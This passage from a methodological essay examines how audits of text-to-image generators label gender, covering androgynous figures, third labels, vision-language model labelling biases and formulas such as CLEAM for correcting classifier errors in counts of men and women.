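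Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, show that one can record a figure's appearance without deciding the figure's identity. They study how generators depict men and women at work, so their prompts name the gender. A vision-language model then describes each picture under instructions to report only what is visible and never infer gender. The researchers track hair length, facial hair and cosmetics separately, as cues that signal gender. An annotator could likewise note that a figure has both a beard and heavy makeup without guessing how such a person would identify.

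The name of the third label makes a difference. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a vision-language model to label 5,675,715 figures as female, male, nonbinary or unclear. The model labelled 332 of them "nonbinary", about one in 17,000, which the researchers considered too few to analyse. Generators may well draw few people who look neither male nor female. But "nonbinary" names an identity, and appearance alone gives a model little basis for choosing it. The count is less informative about how often the model would have chosen "androgynous".

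An audit that offers only "unclear" has a different problem, because it counts a surgeon with an androgynous face together with a surgeon whose back is turned. The same researchers set aside 302,829 images in which no person had a clearly recognisable gender, and worried that some of the people might look non-binary. In the sample they inspected, most of the people were hidden, tiny or blurred, and other images showed infants, body parts or non-human creatures. Annotators need one label for a person who looks androgynous and another for a person they can't see well enough to judge.

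*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) offers the best evidence that two labels are enough in practice. The researchers sorted 15,000 pictures of hospital workers from six generators by hand. They found the vast majority unambiguous, because the generators draw people with pronounced sex characteristics. When a surgical mask or cap hid the cues, they took a majority vote. They replaced only 68 pictures, mostly because they showed two people or nobody.

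If so few figures are ambiguous, a third label would barely change the counts of men and women. It would still be useful, because an empty third category would show that a generator had drawn thousands of hospital workers without a single androgynous one, although patients do meet such people. The majority vote also decided only between male and female, so it could not record that a figure looked like neither.

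Auditors can test which attributes a picture can show. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that explicitly ask for contrasting attributes, and a judge tries to recognise each attribute in the resulting pictures. For gender, the judge recognised both requested attributes in 44% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. For sexual orientation, it recognised both in only 5% to 8%, and it answered "neither" for more than nine in ten neutral images. The researchers conclude that for sexual orientation, a low rate of stereotyped pictures does not show that a generator avoids the stereotype. An auditor could run the same test with prompts for masculine, feminine and androgynous people. If the judge could not recognise the androgynous people, that would be a reason to drop the label.

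### Other reasons for two labels

Labelling people in images only as male or female needs some justification other than that non-binary identity cannot be seen. Male and female identity cannot be seen either, so that reasoning would rule out every gender identity label. If the labels describe presentation instead, which is visible, there is no such reason to exclude anyone.

A common explanation for using only two gender labels is that they come from an existing dataset. *HoloFair* (2026) treats gender as female or male because FairFace, the dataset behind its labels, does so. It does change the other FairFace categories, reducing seven races to five and sorting ages into three groups. It could merge those categories using the existing labels, but adding a third gender would require new ones. This explains why two labels persist, but doesn't show that they are right. Lyu and colleagues call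 for new classifiers that recognise "a wider range of gender expressions", which would make little sense if only two kinds of expression were visible.

A better reason for counting only two groups is that the auditor has a narrow question, such as whether women appear as surgeons as often as men do. That question is worthwhile, and answering it requires only counts of the figures who look like women and those who look like men. The auditor should then describe the result as a comparison of those two groups and say how many figures fitted neither. The comparison alone would not support a claim to have tested for gender bias in general.

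### Can an illegitimate label give a valid measurement?

Angelina Wang, who warned against treating identities as interchangeable, has since worked with Evan Dong to examine this kind of narrow comparison in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026). Many researchers think that software should not predict people's gender. Many also think that studies based on predicted gender have found real discrimination. Dong and Wang argue that these beliefs, which seem to conflict, can both be right because the first is about legitimacy and the second is about validity.

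Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they hold that every gender prediction does this to some degree. It labels people without their input, strengthens the norms that link certain looks to certain genders, and sustains a set of categories that may not fit. An illegitimate prediction has no authority over what people say about themselves. It may still be permissible if its purpose justifies it and it goes no further than that purpose requires. Dong and Wang borrow this distinction from a philosophical account of rights, in which every restriction of a right needs a justification but only an unjustified restriction violates the right.

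A measurement is valid if it supports the claim someone bases on it. An oppressive government might build software that accurately identifies the people it wants to mistreat. The software's labels could be valid, but the government would have no right to assign them.

Dong and Wang also distinguish prediction from imputation. Prediction is any inference of gender from other information, such as a face or a name. Imputation is prediction used to audit or describe something, and its conclusions are about groups or structures, not individuals. In their example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and locations in 2013 to detect racial disparities in car loans. An advertiser who used the same estimates to target particular people would be predicting race but not imputing it. An auditor who labels 100 generated doctors and reports only the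 totals is imputing gender.

Whether imputation gives a valid result depends on which aspect of gender causes the disparity. Dong and Wang illustrate this with four ways of studying employment:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | Self-reported gender identity, to measure differences in wages | Self-reported gender identity, to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
| **Illegitimate** | Perceived gender imputed from online photos, to measure discrimination by online recruiters | Perceived gender imputed from online photos, to measure differences in wages |

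A recruiter who sees only a photo reacts to the gender they perceive, so the person's self-reported gender identity is the wrong data for studying that reaction.

#### Two kinds of sexism

The writer Julia Serano distinguishes between traditional and oppositional sexism. Traditional sexism favours masculinity over femininity and targets people who are female or feminine. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes transphobia and homophobia. The two can combine, as when someone despises a trans woman both for being trans and for being feminine.

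Traditional sexism often depends on what other people perceive. A man who harasses women in the street may also harass a non-binary person he takes for a woman. Dong and Wang therefore conclude that imputed gender can validly measure bias against women and femininity, provided the researcher defines it as perceived gender. They consider it unsuitable for oppositional sexism. Misgendering, for instance, is a conflict between a label and a person's identity, and imputation supplies only the label.

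Image generators are one of Dong and Wang's three case studies. They agree that nobody can misgender a generated person, because no real person exists to be insulted or to have authority over the identity. The pictures contain only aspects such as perceived gender, so a count of perceived women can validly measure how often a generator shows women. This makes image generators an easier case than films, where software labels real actors and may misgender them. But Dong and Wang consider the labels illegitimate in both cases, because labeling reinforces gender norms and makes it seem normal to read gender from a picture.

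Their general advice on imputation also suits image audits. Researchers should define perceived gender for a particular setting and collect judgements from people in that setting. To study how recruiters treat candidates, they should ask recruiters. By the same logic, researchers auditing pictures for German schoolbooks should ask German viewers. They should also report totals and, where a classifier gives a continuous score, use that score instead of forcing each person into a category.

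The argument seems right about traditional sexism, but the claim about oppositional sexism is too broad for generated images. Dong and Wang concede that people who look gender-nonconforming can suffer discrimination whatever their identity, and that imputation could detect some of it by recognising visible markers of underrepresented genders. Suppose a generator often draws androgynous people as criminals and never as doctors. An auditor who labelled figures as masculine, feminine or androgynous would find the pattern, but would miss it with only the first two labels. Even with all three, the auditor couldn't conclude that the generator is biased against non-binary people as such, since many of them don't look androgynous. Showing that bias requires tests that don't rely on guessing anyone's gender.

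### Testing for sex instead of gender

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by saying that they test for sex. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses datasets of faces edited to change one attribute at a time. The paper calls the attribute "sex" because "gender" might imply a social identity, and it defines sex by ten perceived facial attributes. On this view, a test needs no non-binary category because it does not measure identity.

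This position is more consistent than the argument that non-binary identity cannot be seen. A non-binary person also has a sex, so "non-binary" would be out of place on a list of sexes. Luo and colleagues confuse sex with gender when they name their attribute "Sex" and then justify its two categories by the difficulty of seeing non-binary gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti lend the position some support by arguing that the outputs of face classifiers correspond at best to female and male, not to woman and man, because the software relies on features that correlate with sex.

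The best reply is that a generated figure has no sex, just as it has no identity. It has no chromosomes or organs, only a surface that viewers interpret, so an audit of sex is also an audit of perception. Even when only two sexes are considered, a viewer may be unable to tell which one a figure suggests. The paper on the edited faces acknowledges that a binary label struggles to represent such complex and intertwined features. A test of sex therefore needs a "can't tell" option, even if it leaves out "non-binary".

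The label may also depend on things other than the body. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to separate photographs of people labelled "male" from those of people labelled "female". They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture from one group above a random picture from the other, so 50% is guessing. On COCO, a widely used image dataset, the classifier scored 93.4% with the whole photograph and 70.8% when a rectangle completely covered the person. A simple model given only the picture's average red, green and blue values scored 58.0%, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields.

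Meister and colleagues infer an "incoherence of gender prediction" because a label that seems to describe a person may partly describe the scenery. Not every audit necessarily has this problem, because they trained their classifiers specifically to find such cues, and software that crops the picture to the face uses much less of the background. But calling the output "sex" does not show that it came from bodily features.

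### Do labels on invented people do harm?

The opposite objection is that auditors should not label generated people at all. Labelling can harm real people even though the people in the images do not exist, because each audit teaches readers that a face reveals a gender, and the software that labels generated faces also works on real ones. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the two labels in their own research reinforce a binary idea of gender, and that renaming a gender classifier does not change what it is.

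The software risk is easy to accept, since auditors already use general-purpose programs such as DeepFace. Dong and Wang argue that an audit's labels influence what the public believes about gender, but they don't measure how much.

An auditor can reply that generators spread norms too, and to far more people than will ever read an audit. When GPT Image 1.5 draws "a human being" as a man almost every time, people can't object without noticing that the figures look like men. Dong and Wang accept this kind of reason, but only if the audit brings a benefit that no other reasonable method could achieve and the auditor keeps the harm as small as possible. An auditor can ask human annotators instead of training another classifier, write "looks like a man" instead of "is a man", and publish totals without labels for individual pictures. Offering a label for androgynous figures also helps, because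 annotators then don't have to pretend that everyone looks like a man or a woman. The concern about harmful norms is therefore a stronger objection to audits with two labels than to audits with three.

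## What does a two-label gender test do with androgynous figures?

Suppose an image generator draws a surgeon whose face, hair and clothes leave viewers unsure whether the surgeon is a man or a woman. The surgeon looks androgynous, which does not imply being non-binary. An audit that counts only men and women has no category for this figure. The labeller may pick one of the two labels anyway, the auditor may drop the picture as unclear, or a filter may remove it before the count. In all three cases, the published shares of men and women still add up to 100%.

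### Forced choices, dropped figures and filters

In a forced choice, the labeller must pick an answer from a fixed list, even if none fits. Auditors who use DeepFace or CLIP label gender this way, so an androgynous surgeon appears in the results as a man or a woman, and readers cannot tell this surgeon from the others.

Some auditors offer a third answer and then leave it out of the calculation. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of how grammatical gender affects generated pictures, asked three vision-language models whether the people in each image were male, female or neither. The researchers accepted a label if at least two models agreed on it and recorded "neither" if all three disagreed. They then divided the number of male images by the total number of male and female images. This excluded a figure if the models gave three different answers, but counted it as male if two of them answered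 "male".

Filters can have the same effect. Lyu and colleagues report that, averaged over three generators, 63.57% of images showed men and 24.18% showed women. The remaining 12% or so fell into a category for low-quality images. Readers can't tell from those totals whether any of these images showed an androgynous person.

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* used a labelling model that could answer "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell" for each person. The researchers removed every image in which nobody had a clear gender, and every image with at least one man and one woman. They kept images that showed a man alongside someone "unclear", because the unclear person was often part of the background. A picture of a man with an androgynous colleague therefore counts as a male image. They also dropped a prompt for a given generator if fewer than 100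 of its 200 images survived, so a prompt that produced mostly androgynous figures would be missing from that generator's results.

### Two generators with the same score

Model A draws 50 masculine and 50 feminine figures in every 100. Model B draws 45 masculine, 45 feminine and 10 androgynous figures. An auditor tests both with a two-label classifier that labels every masculine and feminine figure correctly and splits the androgynous ones evenly. For model B, the auditor counts 45 + 5 = 50 men and the same number of women. Both models have a total variation distance of 0 from equal shares and look perfectly balanced, although only model B draws androgynous figures.

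Now suppose the classifier labels 80% of the androgynous figures male. It then counts 45 + 8 = 53 men and 45 + 2 = 47 women in Model B's images. Model B seems to favour men slightly, although it draws masculine and feminine figures equally often.

| What happens to model B's 10 androgynous figures | Male share | Female share | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier splits them evenly | 50% | 50% | 0 |
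| The classifier labels eight of them male | 53% | 47% | 0.03 |
| The auditor drops them | 50% (45 of 90) | 50% (45 of 90) | 0 |

The auditor cannot work backwards from these results. Let *m*, *f* and *a* be the true shares of masculine, feminine and androgynous figures, and let *q* be the fraction of androgynous figures that the classifier labels male. The measured male share, *M*, is then:

M = m + q × a

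The true shares must also add up to 1:

m + f + a = 1

The measured female share is simply 1 − *M*, so it adds no information. That leaves two equations for three unknown shares, even if the auditor knows *q*. With *q* at 0.8, all of these generators would produce the same result of 53% men and 47% women:

| Masculine | Feminine | Androgynous | Difference between masculine and feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
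| 53% | 47% | 0% | 6 points more masculine |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | None |
| 37% | 43% | 20% | 6 points more feminine |

The test therefore can't always show whether a generator draws more masculine or more feminine figures. How much this matters depends on how common androgynous figures are. The true masculine share must lie between *M* − *a* and *M*, so if at most 1% of figures are androgynous, *M* is at most one percentage point too high. That error may be acceptable in an audit that only compares men with women, but the audit still wouldn't measure how often the generator draws androgynous people.

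### Why the split is unlikely to be even

Vision-language models tend to choose "male" when they have to guess a person's gender. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of people in 15 occupations, with their faces missing or obscured. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then showed four open models 60 pictures per occupation. For each picture, they asked the model to describe what the person was doing and, as a second question, to guess in one word whether the person was male or female.

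Three of the four models almost never mentioned gender in their descriptions. When all four had to choose a gender, they labelled every firefighter and chef male. They also labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four models answered "female" more often than "male". Tests with real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results, so the pattern does not seem to come from the way the researchers made the pictures.

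The fraction of obscured figures labelled male therefore changes with the occupation. One of the models, Qwen2-VL, labelled 100% of the chefs male but only 12% of the makeup artists. Suppose a generator draws 45% masculine, 45% feminine and 10% androgynous figures for both jobs, and Qwen2-VL divides the androgynous figures in the same proportions as the obscured ones. The audit would report 55% men among chefs and 46% among makeup artists. The nine-point gap would come entirely from the labelling model, although it would look like a stereotype in the generator.

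An obscured figure gives the viewer almost no gender cues, while an androgynous one may give plenty that conflict, such as a beard and heavy makeup. Labelling models might split androgynous figures differently. Cropping the picture to the person, as some auditors do, should reduce the influence of the setting, though it leaves the clothes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female association they measured inside Qwen2-VL.

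Human annotators are unlikely to split androgynous figures evenly between male and female. *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman* cites experiments in which people tended to see ambiguous figures as male, whether they were shown faces, bodies, hands or even walking figures made only of points. Some researchers therefore make their test pictures more feminine so that viewers find them ambiguous.

### How many androgynous figures have auditors found?

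The largest count comes from *A Large Scale Analysis*. The researchers wrote 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and jobs. They made 200 images per prompt with each of five generators, for a total of 3,217,000. A detection program found each person and cropped the image around them, and a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, labelled the crops.

When the researchers added "nonbinary" to the options, the model chose it for only 332 of the 5,675,715 people, though the word describes an identity, not an appearance. In an earlier test on 229 pictures of single people, the model matched the human annotators' gender labels in 228. That is a good result for recognising men and women, but it does not show how the model labels androgynous people.

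Androgynous figures might also be among the 302,829 images, 9.4% of the total, that the researchers removed because nobody in them had a recognisable gender. In the sample they inspected, most of the people were hidden, tiny or blurred, and they found no evidence of non-binary people.

This suggests that most of the removed images are not of androgynous people, but even a small fraction of such a large group could be many images. The study does not give the sample size. If the researchers had looked at 100 random images and found no androgynous people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 9,000 images, which is 27 times the number of people the model labelled "nonbinary".

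*Beyond the Prompt*, the study of hospital professions, avoids relying on an unreliable labelling model because its four authors labelled all 15,000 images by hand. They used six generators, five professions and five versions of each prompt, with 100 images for each combination. They report finding no androgynous figures. If they would have recognised every such figure, finding none in 15,000 images suggests a rate below about one in 5,000.

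The prompts may have made androgynous figures less likely. All of them specified an ultra-realistic portrait, and none specified an androgynous person. Some added "beautiful" or "corporate", which pushed some generators strongly towards one gender. When prompted for surgeons, FLUX.1-dev produced men in 5% of the "beautiful" portraits and 67% of the "corporate" ones.

The authors also agreed unanimously on the gender of every figure whose surgical mask and head covering hid some of the usual cues. The eyes and build may have been enough, but the authors knew which profession they had requested, and three of the six generators drew only male surgeons, so they may have relied partly on what they expected to see. Their agreement shows that the labels were consistent, but not that an outsider would have found every figure easy to classify.

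### When labellers see something and explain it away

Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, labelled the figures in pictures of groups of workers from DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 as male, female or unknown. They found a few figures that mixed male and female features or lacked the usual signs of either. They considered the mixed figures more likely to be image generation errors than an attempt at diversity.

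An androgynous figure may be the result of a generator's error, but that does not matter for the count. Generators have no intentions when they produce pictures of men either, and auditors count those men. If a viewer would see an androgynous person, the picture shows one, whatever caused it. An error that gives someone three hands is different, because it affects whether the figure looks like a person at all.

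The "unknown" label also covered people in masks or space helmets and people seen from behind. In most groups of images it applied to nobody or to one person. The exception was DALL-E's pictures of social and educational workers from English prompts, where it applied to six of 92 people (6.5%). The researchers count these six in the percentages but leave them out of the significance tests, which compare only men and women.

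### The same pictures with two different labellers

Chakraborty and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the number of ambiguous figures depends on the labeller. In their study of generated images of people at work, men were more often doing the job and women more often posing for the camera. They changed how the generator builds the picture to reduce this difference.

The tested generators turn random noise into an image over 20 to 50 steps, and the layout forms early. For the first steps, the modified generator follows the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman", so men and women start from a shared layout. It then follows only the gender in the prompt. The modification removed most of the difference in pose and activity, but it also softened the visible cues of gender (hair length, facial hair and cosmetics). In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the difference between men and women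 on these cues fell by about 12%.

Two vision-language models then labelled the perceived gender of the people. Gemini 3.5 Flash could answer "masculine", "feminine" or "indeterminate". It perceived the requested gender in 100% of the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 images and 99.9% of the modified ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a subset of 800 of these images and never chose the opposite gender, but it was less often sure:

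| Images Claude labelled unclear | Original generator | Modified generator |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 21% |
| Men | 1% | 0.5% |

An auditor who used only Gemini would conclude that Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws almost no ambiguous people and that the modification changed nothing. Claude's labels suggest that about one woman in eight was ambiguous before the modification and one in five after it. A two-label test would also have missed the change, because it would have had to label each of these figures as a man or a woman.

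The increase from 13% to 21% is less certain than the difference between the two models. The 800 images include only about 200 women from each version of the generator, so the eight-point increase has a margin of error of roughly seven points. No human annotators checked the labels, so we don't know which model was closer to what people would see. The "unclear" label may also include women whose faces were hard to see, not just women who looked androgynous. Every prompt asked for a man or a woman, so the experiment shows how the models label softened gender cues, not how they label people meant to look androgynous.

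Human viewers showed a similar imbalance between women and men in *Converging Evidence of Ubiquitous Male Bias in Human Sex Perception*. After briefly seeing silhouettes of faces in profile, they labeled 46% to 49% of the female profiles and 38% to 41% of the male ones "androgynous", depending on viewing time. A third label can therefore reduce the count of women more than the count of men, which is another reason to report the two-label results alongside the three-label results.

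### Rare figures or a rarely used label?

The counts may be low because generators seldom draw androgynous people or because labellers seldom label them "nonbinary". The counts alone don't show which. InternVL2-8B applied the label 332 times, which would mean 332 androgynous people if it labelled all of them this way, but about 33,000, or 0.6% of everyone in the pictures, if it labelled only one in 100 this way.

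The best evidence that androgynous figures are rare comes from people who looked at the images. *Beyond the Prompt* found none, and Böckling and colleagues found only a few. Both report that the generators usually marked gender very clearly. Böckling and colleagues, for instance, saw skirts, long hair and high heels on the women in DALL-E's pictures, and beards and suits on the men. A generator that exaggerates the usual signs of gender is unlikely to produce many androgynous figures.

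The evidence that labellers underuse the label comes mainly from software. Claude and Gemini disagreed about the same generator's pictures, and *A Large Scale Analysis* says that current vision-language models rarely consider non-binary gender. The paper gives this as one reason for counting only men and women. Its other reason is that generators do not draw features that clearly indicate non-binary gender. But if the paper relies on the labelling model to show how rare such figures are, the model's tendency to overlook non-binary gender weakens that evidence.

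Both explanations are probably partly right. The generators in these studies do seem to produce few androgynous figures when given ordinary prompts about jobs. The number 332 is weak evidence for this, because nobody has shown how often InternVL2-8B would recognise an androgynous person.

### A control with known androgynous figures

An auditor can separate the two explanations by testing the labeller on images requested as androgynous. For each occupation in the main audit, the auditor would ask for a masculine-looking, a feminine-looking and an androgynous-looking person. The prompts should describe appearance, because an identity term such as "nonbinary" does not guarantee an androgynous look. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) used identity terms in its prompts, which suits a study of how generators depict those identities.

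Asking for an androgynous figure doesn't guarantee one either, so several people who have not seen the prompts should rate each figure on a scale from masculine to feminine. The auditor keeps the requested figures that they place near the middle, mixes them with images from neutral prompts such as "a surgeon", and gives the whole set to the labeller with "androgynous" as an option and a separate label for people who are hard to see. If the labeller then finds few androgynous people among the neutral images, the control helps to explain why:

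| Do people find the requested figures androgynous? | Does the labeller call them androgynous? | Likely explanation for the low count |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Usually | The generator rarely draws androgynous people unless asked |
| Yes | Rarely | The labeller may be missing them, so the count says little |
| No | Either way | The generator did not draw what the prompt asked for, so the labeller needs a different test |

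The control also allows a rough correction. Suppose the labeller calls 40% of the known androgynous figures androgynous and never uses that label for anyone else. If it uses the label for 0.5% of the people in the neutral images, the true share is about 0.005 / 0.40 = 1.25%. The true share may be higher if figures drawn on request are more obviously androgynous than those in the neutral images. Running the known androgynous figures again with only two labels would show what fraction the labeller calls male, which is the unknown *q* in the worked example.

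If the generator can't draw androgynous people, the auditor could edit photographs instead. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took eight photographs for each of six occupations and made ten versions of each, changing the race and gender suggested by the face while keeping the same clothes, pose and background. In the paper's quality check, 97.9% of the edited images showed the intended race and gender. An auditor could add an androgynous version of each photograph. Any difference between the labels for the male, female and androgynous versions would then come from the face, not the clothes or background.

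When people do the labelling, the proportion of androgynous figures in the set also matters. Annotators who see them in half the pictures may come to expect them and use the androgynous label more freely than they would in a real audit. Mixing a few into many ordinary pictures would make the test more realistic.

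## How far do classifier errors distort the counts?

An audit can miscount men and women even if the generator never draws an androgynous figure, because attribute classifiers mistake some women for men and some men for women. An auditor who knows how often each mistake happens can use a short formula to calculate how far the count is off and correct it. As before, a label is correct if it agrees with what human viewers see.

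### The formula

Let *p* be the true share of women among the generated figures, *a_f* the fraction of women that the classifier labels correctly, and *a_m* the fraction of men that it labels correctly. The measured share of women consists of the women it recognises plus the men it mistakes for women:

measured = p × a_f + (1 − p) × (1 − a_m)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (measured − (1 − a_m)) / (a_f + a_m − 1)

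Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Face++, the commercial service that BiasPainter relied on, correctly labelled 98.12% of men and 77.06% of women when Lyu and colleagues tested it on generated images. With those rates, a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women would appear to draw 39.5% women:

0.5 × 0.7706 + 0.5 × 0.0188 = 0.3947

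The correction restores the true share:

(0.3947 − 0.0188) / (0.7706 + 0.9812 − 1) = 0.50

The size of the error depends on the true share:

| True share of women | Share measured with Face++ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 39.5% |
| 64% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 69.5% |
| 100% | 77.1% |

The count is nearly right for jobs that the generator depicts as almost entirely male, and least accurate for jobs it depicts as female. If a generator drew every nurse as a woman, the audit would count 23% of them as men and so understate the stereotype. The audit would also find a bias towards men in a balanced set of images, and would report an even split when 64% of the people shown were women.

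### The 2025 comparison of gender detectors

Lyu and colleagues tested seven automatic methods against human labels. They wrote 100 prompts by combining the phrase "a photo of one real person" with 40 professions, 30 personality traits, 10 activities, 10 objects and 10 places. They made 20 images per prompt with each of three generators, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, or 6,000 images in all. Two people independently labelled every image. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

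The annotators classed about 12% of the images as low-quality. Most of these showed several people, nobody or no visible face. A good detector should discard these unclear images and keep the rest. The table shows how well each method did this, and how accurately it labelled the clear images it kept. The last column applies the formula to a generator that draws equal numbers of men and women.

| Detector | Unclear images discarded | Clear images kept | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Women measured if the true share is 50% |
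|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 46.4% |
| CLIP-Prob | 98.1% | 19.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 47.3% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 45.1% | 66.2% | 96.5% | 37.4% | 20.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 38.3% | 63.7% | 98.8% | 88.3% | 44.8% |
| Face++ | 71.2% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |
| MiVOLO | 15.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 81.4% | 41.3% |
| FairFace | 71.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 44.8% |

All seven were less accurate for women than for men, so all seven would undercount women in a balanced set.

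The Face++ figures cover fewer images than the others because Face++ returned no predictions for Stable Diffusion 3. Its accuracy was measured only on images from the other two generators. About three quarters of the women in those images came from Dreamlike, so the 77% mostly reflects how Face++ classifies Dreamlike's images of women.

The accuracies also leave out the unclear images that a detector labels instead of discarding. Face++ assigned a gender to 29% of the unclear images, and these made up about 5% of everything it labelled. They add to the counts of men and women, but the formula has no term for them.

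#### Accurate labels, inaccurate audits

CLIP-Prob has the highest accuracy in the table but gave the worst estimates of bias for all three generators. It discards images in which it finds no face, and then any image for which CLIP is less than 90% confident. Together these rules removed 81% of the clear images (4,244). The remaining images were easy to label but unrepresentative. The study's bias score runs from 0, when every prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, to 1, when every prompt produces only one gender. Dreamlike scored 0.63 with human labels and 0.80 with CLIP-Prob.

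CLIP-Uncertain adds a sentence about "a person with an uncertain gender" to the usual ones about men and women, so that the classifier is not forced to choose between the two. However, the method discarded a third of the clear images and labelled most of the remaining women as men.

MiVOLO, by contrast, mislabelled almost a fifth of women, yet came within 3% of the true bias score for each generator. Counting women as men makes male-dominated prompts look more one-sided and female-dominated prompts less so, and these errors can offset each other when averaged across prompts. But they remain in the results for individual prompts. For Dreamlike, MiVOLO's estimate of the share of men was off by an average of about ten percentage points per prompt.

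Lyu and colleagues then built their own detector, CLIP-Enhance. It discards images without a clear face or with a second person more than half as large as the main one, crops the rest to the main person, and uses CLIP to classify gender. Its bias scores were within 1.3% of the human scores, and its accuracy for women was 92.4%. But they designed and tested it on the same 6,000 images, so it may perform worse on new ones.

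#### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

An auditor needs separate accuracies for men and women because overall accuracy doesn't show how the errors are split between them. Face++ is 91.6% accurate overall but mislabels nearly one woman in four.

Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to classify their images, and it counted 76.4% men and 23.6% women. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in image generators, reports that DeepFace was 95.7% accurate for gender on a curated set of images. Other statistics in the paper imply an accuracy of about 98.8% for one gender and 92.6% for the other, but it does not specify which is which. The true share of women in Gupta and Brown's images would be about 24.5% if DeepFace is worse at recognising women, or about 17.7% if it is worse at recognising men. Both estimates assume that DeepFace is as accurate on their images as it was on the curated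 set.

### CLEAM

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) introduced this correction to the study of image generators under the name CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). Earlier researchers had assumed that a highly accurate classifier would give a nearly correct count.

To test it, the researchers needed generated images with known labels. They took about 9,000 faces each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. Both are GANs, an older type of generator that produces random faces without a prompt. Crowd workers labelled each face for gender and for whether the hair was black. The researchers also collected gender labels for about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images made from four neutral prompts, such as "A photo with the face of one person".

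CLEAM's error model has four possible outcomes for each image:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A woman labelled as a woman | p × a_f |
| A woman labelled as a man | p × (1 − a_f) |
| A man labelled as a man | (1 − p) × a_m |
| A man labelled as a woman | (1 − p) × (1 − a_m) |

Adding the two outcomes that end in the label "woman" gives the formula for the measured share. The auditor runs the classifier on several batches of images (Teo and colleagues used 30 batches of 400), averages the measured shares and corrects the average. The variation between batches gives a 95% confidence interval for the measured share, and correcting both ends gives an interval for the true share.

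Human labellers labelled 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces as women. A classifier with accuracies of 94.7% for women and 98.3% for men gave 61.0%, and CLEAM corrected this to 63.8%. The correction reduced the gap from the human-labelled share from 3.2 percentage points to 0.4. Teo and colleagues report this as a drop in relative error, the gap divided by the human-labelled share, from 4.98% to 0.62%.

The correction made a larger difference with a weaker classifier, which correctly identified 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men. The uncorrected count was 53.2% women, which many auditors would accept as roughly balanced, but the estimate after CLEAM's correction was 63.6%.

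Teo and colleagues also point out that some published methods for reducing bias, including one of their own, had reported improvements of under 1%, much smaller than these measurement errors. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the improvements were illusory. If the classifier is equally accurate on both generators, the formula gives:

measured₁ − measured₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (a_f + a_m − 1)

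With any classifier better than guessing, the last factor is between 0 and 1. The errors therefore shrink the measured difference between two generators without changing which one appears to draw more women. They can still change which one appears closer to 50%, as the Face++ figures show.

### Other ways to allow for errors

Lyu and colleagues later measured detectors' accuracy separately for men and women, but used the results to choose and improve detectors rather than to correct the counts.

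In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) build the classifier's errors into a significance test. To test whether a set of faces is half female, they replace a fraction of the classifier's labels, equal to its overall error rate, with the results of coin flips. If the classifier is 94% accurate, they replace 6% of the labels. They then test whether the female share differs significantly from 50%, repeat the process many times and take the median result.

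This method makes an auditor more cautious about claiming bias, but it cannot uncover bias hidden by classifier errors, because the coin flips always pull the count towards the target. For the StyleGAN2 faces that the weaker classifier measured as 53.2% female, the method would give about 52.7%, further from the true 64.2%. It also gives only limited protection against false alarms when the classifier misclassifies one gender more often than the other. With the Face++ error rates, it would move a balanced generator's measured female share from 39.5% to only 40.8%, which would still look like clear bias in a sample of 1,000.

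Of 135 tests of gender, age and skin type, six gave results consistent with the target before the adjustment and 20 did after it. Lafargue and colleagues accept some leniency so that too many false alarms don't put people off using the tool.

### Do the accuracies carry over?

The correction needs classifier accuracies that hold for the generator, prompts and visual style in the audit. Teo and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs and found it close to the accuracy on their generated faces. This was a fairly easy case, because the GANs had learned from photographs of celebrities, the validation photographs also showed celebrities, and the Stable Diffusion prompts all specified a face. A surgeon in a mask or a farmer in a watercolour may be much harder to label.

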